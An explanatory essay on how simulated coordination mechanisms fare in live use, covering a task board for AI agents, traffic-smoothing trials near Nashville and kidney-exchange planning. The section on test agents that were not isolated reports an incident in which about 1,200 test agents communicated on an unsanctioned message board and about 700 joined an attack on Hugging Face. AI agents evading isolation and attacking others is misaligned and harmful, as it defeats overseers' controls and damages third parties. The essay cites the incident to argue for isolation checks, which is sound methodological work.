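Before any agent relies on the board, the company can have the software record each claim and work out what the agents would have seen, without showing them anything. Suppose that in 90 of 1,000 recorded choices, an agent picked a task that a colleague was already doing, and that in 30 of those cases the colleague's claim would have appeared too late. The board could have warned the agents about only 60 of the 90 clashes.

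Silent running takes little effort, puts no work at risk and tests the simulation's assumption about delays. It can't show whether the agents would have acted on the warnings or what they would have done differently. It would also have missed the queue that slowed Cursor's agents, because no agent reads the board during silent running and so none waits for a lock on it.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that increase exposure to possible harm. The company might start with five agents on unimportant tasks, with a person checking their work, then move to 20 and finally 40. Each stage needs a stopping rule that the company writes down beforehand, such as withdrawing the board if two or more of the first ten projects stall.

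This rule stops the release 85% of the time if 30% of all projects would stall, and less than 2% of the time if only 2% would. But if 10% would stall, it fails to stop the release about three times out of four, so the company may want a stricter rule or a longer stage.

A staged release limits the damage but measures a benefit poorly. The tasks and the language model may change between stages, and a queue that forms among 20 agents may not form among five. Stopping early because the results look good also tends to exaggerate the effect, since a lucky start makes stopping more likely. The company can account for changes between stages by switching the board on and off within each stage.

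### Publishing the predicted live effect first

A live trial can test the simulation as well as the board if the researcher publishes a predicted live effect before the trial starts. In the earlier example, the simulation predicted a reduction of 5 points, with a standard error of 1 point from the runs and a standard deviation of 4 points for the discrepancy between model and reality. The live trial adds an error of its own. If its standard error is 2 points, the gap between the predicted and measured effects has a variance of

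1² + 4² + 2² = 21.

The measured reduction should then fall between −4 and 14 points 95% of the time. A researcher who assumed the model was perfect would leave out the 4² and predict 0.6 to 9.4 points.

Suppose that repeated work rises by 1 point in the live trial, which is a reduction of −1. The wide interval contains this result and the narrow one doesn't. But a researcher could avoid ever being wrong by predicting anything from −50 to 50 points. One way to discourage this is the interval score, on which lower is better. For a 95% interval from l to u, it equals

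(u − l) + 40 × d,

where d is how far the result lies outside the interval (zero if it lies inside). The wide interval scores 18 and the narrow one about 73. If the live reduction had been 5 points, the narrow interval would have scored better, with 8.8 against 18.

One trial is a weak test of an interval as wide as 18 points. If the company tests ten mechanisms this way and the intervals are accurate, there is only about a 1% chance that three or more results will fall outside them. That many misses would be a good reason to widen future intervals.

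The published prediction should also give the expected repeated work in each arm, the delay before claims appear and the share of choices made after reading the board. Otherwise two errors may cancel out and make a bad model look accurate. A rival prediction that needs no simulation, such as the effect of the last mechanism the company introduced, is also useful. If the rival is just as accurate, the simulation has added nothing to the forecast. The date of the prediction must be beyond dispute, as it is in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting contest.

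### Traffic smoothing, from a ring to a motorway

Traffic researchers have taken one coordination mechanism, a program that controls a few cars in dense traffic, from simulations and test tracks to an open road. In dense traffic, small changes of speed can grow into stop-and-go waves, which travel backwards along the road and waste fuel as drivers brake and accelerate. A controlled car can absorb a wave by slowing down early and leaving a larger gap, so that the cars behind it drive more steadily.

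In the experiments for *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), 22 cars drove around a circular track, with instructions to drive safely and try to close any widening gap to the car ahead. Stop-and-go waves formed without any obstacle, and a single controlled car could dampen them. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave reappeared when the controlled car returned to human driving at the end. This is good evidence that the control had removed the wave, since a gradual improvement in the drivers' skill would have lasted.

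*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a 15% cut in carbon dioxide for one ring-road experiment, calculated with a standard emissions model. But the ring favoured the mechanism. It had one lane, so nobody could cut into the gap in front of the controlled car. Ji and colleagues add that all the cars drove below 30 miles per hour and that waves were roughly ten times as frequent as on real roads.

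In November 2022, the CIRCLES research project put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to the project's final report, *CIRCLES*, these vehicles made up more than 2% of the local traffic. Comparing the automated vehicles with the cars around them would have repeated the mistake of the half-team trial, because the other cars were supposed to benefit too.

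Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, 2024) trained controllers by trial and error in simulation and then deployed them in the Nashville trial. In their survey of published results, Ji and colleagues list two kinds of controller with figures for carbon dioxide saved both on recorded traffic and on real roads.

| Controller | Saving in simulation on recorded traffic | Saving in the field |
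|---|---|---|
| Follows information from a car further ahead | 34% | 20% |
| Trained by trial and error (Jang and colleagues) | 35% | 12–16% |

Both mechanisms worked in live use, so the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the effect. But the live savings were only a third to three-fifths of the simulated savings.

No experiment has isolated the reason for either discrepancy. The 34% figure is based on recorded traffic with only about seven waves, and the matching field test took place on city streets with mild congestion, so the two figures describe different conditions. A more general reason is that smoothing a wave can require a gap of up to 0.2 miles (about 320 metres), and in earlier field experiments other drivers moved into such gaps and impatient ones followed too closely. Ji and colleagues say that existing studies largely assume the gap can be kept, and may therefore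 overestimate the savings.

Their own calculation supports this. They took nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the Nashville road and worked out a smoother trip for each car, with the same start, end and travel time. They did not let the smoother car overtake the original or fall more than 0.1 miles behind it. Under these limits, carbon dioxide from passenger cars fell by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane. The calculation uses car movements reconstructed from average speeds, and a different emissions model from the one Jang's group used. Even so, 35% looks unachievable on ordinary days on that road.

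A simulation that included more of the road's conditions came closer to the fuel savings of 12% to 16% in the live trial. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues replayed recordings from the same road with 4% automated cars and report fuel savings of over 15% when there were many waves. They measured savings as a rise in miles per gallon, and a 15% rise means using 13% less fuel. The smoothing was weaker when they let simulated drivers change lanes. The simulation had about twice the trial's share of automated cars, so some of the agreement may be luck.

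*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) follows one of the 100 cars through a single wave on the morning of 16 November. The variance of speeds was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 metres behind it than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead. But among all the cars up to 1,400 metres behind, the variance was 5% higher than among those ahead, although the paper's introduction says it was 50% lower over that distance.

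The wave might also have died out by itself at that spot. To check this, Hayat and colleagues looked at another lane, where the wave continued through the whole stretch. They chose a lane that wasn't next to the controlled car's, because the car might have influenced traffic in the neighbouring lane. This is a sensible precaution, but traffic in the two lanes may differ in other ways, and one wave isn't enough to establish the average effect.

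The controller also had problems on the road that its design had not fully allowed for. The front sensor lost track of the car ahead several times, which could make the controller misjudge the gap. Another car cutting in closely could switch the controller off, and the controller could not start below 20 miles per hour. In slow traffic, the driver was supposed to follow the computer's commands by hand with help from a researcher in the passenger seat, which the driver of a commercial version would not have.

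It is unclear whether the project predicted its live result. CIRCLES says on its website that smoothing real traffic could save at least 10% of energy, and the field figures of 12% to 16% fit this. But the page is undated and mentions the 2022 trial in the past tense, so the claim may have been written after the trial. It also has no upper limit, so a saving of 40% would have fit it too.

### Kidney transplants that stayed on paper

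A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. In a two-way swap, each donor gives a kidney to the other donor's patient. Longer cycles involve more pairs, while a chain starts with a donor who has no patient of their own. A program searches the pool of patients and donors for the best set of exchanges.

The simplest planning models assume that every planned transplant will take place. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) reports that in the United Kingdom's national programme, only around 69% of selected transplants went ahead between 2019 and 2023. Counting every planned transplant as completed would have overstated the total by about 45%. Some transplants are cancelled because a patient or donor falls ill, or because late laboratory tests show that a pair is incompatible. According to *Position-Indexed Formulations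 for Kidney Exchange* (2016), others are cancelled because the patient has already received a kidney from elsewhere.

One failed transplant can stop others. Suppose that each planned transplant is possible with probability p, independently of the rest. A cycle of k transplants goes ahead only if all of them are possible, so it produces on average

k × pᵏ

transplants. A chain can proceed until its first failure, so it produces p + p² + … + pᵏ.

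| Planned exchange | Transplants if nothing fails | Average at p = 0.9 | Average at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way swap | 2 | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| Three-way cycle | 3 | 2.19 | 0.65 |
| Chain of three | 3 | 2.44 | 1.18 |

A planner that ignores failure always prefers a three-way cycle to a two-way swap, but the swap produces more transplants on average once p drops below two-thirds. Ignoring failure can therefore lead the planner to choose the worse plan, as well as to overestimate the number of transplants. *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty* (2020) warns that planners who ignore failure may choose long cycles and chains that are likely to collapse.

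This is a failure of the planning model. Kidney exchange itself works, since more than two-thirds of the planned UK transplants took place. Researchers have responded by including the chance of failure in their software. The simulator in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), modelled largely on an American exchange, carries out each match with a probability of 0.5. We can't tell from the British figure of 69% whether 0.5 is too pessimistic, because the two exchanges differ and the British figure counts individual transplants.

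A uniform failure rate can also hide which patients lose out. According to *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach to Two-stage Robust Optimization in Kidney Exchange* (2022), exchanges for highly sensitised patients, who have few suitable donors, tend to fail more often than others. A planner that maximises the expected number of transplants may therefore pass over these patients.

Another remedy is to check some of the possible transplants before choosing the final plan. *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (2020) tested this on invented data and real US records. The tests assumed that the failure rates were known and that nobody acted strategically, though according to the paper, hospitals and patients are likely to do so in practice. A live trial might therefore give different results, for example if a hospital avoided checks that could make its patient less likely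 to get a match.

### Test agents that were not isolated

Most statistical methods for simulation assume that runs don't influence one another, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that this assumption can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI test agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

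Counting those agents as 1,200 independent observations would have been a serious mistake. The earlier formula for agents in the same run also applies to runs that share a channel. With a hypothetical correlation of only 0.05, 1,200 runs would estimate an average about as precisely as 20 independent runs.

Messages between the arms can also give control agents access to the mechanism being tested. If control agents learn which tasks their counterparts have claimed, they have the information that a task board would give them.

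Researchers should therefore test isolation as they test the rest of the program. They can put a different meaningless code word in each run and search the records of all the other runs for it. Finding a code word in another run's records proves that there is a leak, though finding none doesn't prove that the runs are isolated. They can also check whether runs made at the same time resemble one another more than runs made on different days. We can't tell from one incident how common such leaks are, but it is reason enough to check isolation in any experiment whose agents can use tools.

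### What live evidence lacks

Live trials are hard to repeat. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* reports that the Nashville trial took the coordinated work of several teams. Hayat and colleagues' result comes from one traffic wave, while a simulation of the same road can produce a thousand waves overnight.

Researchers also can't replay a live trial under the same conditions. In simulation, they can use paired seeds to run the same morning with and without the controlled car. On the real road, 16 November happened only once, so the comparison has to come from other cars, lanes or days. A live trial therefore needs more repetitions than a paired simulation to reach the same precision, but researchers usually run fewer.

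A trial is likely to miss rare failures. If the company tries the board on 20 projects and none stalls, the true stall rate could still be as high as 14%. Close supervision during the trial may also hide failures, because someone watching the agents will release a stuck claim before it does damage.

A live result also comes from one company, and the effect may differ at another. Suppose the board's true effect varies between companies with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between the effects at two randomly chosen companies then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. Even if one company measured its own effect perfectly, the other could use that result to predict its own effect only to within about 11 points either way.

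The result also applies only to the period of the trial. If the provider updates the language model a month later, the company will have measured a team of agents it no longer uses. It can keep the measurement current by switching the board off for a random week every few months, though some work will be repeated in those weeks.
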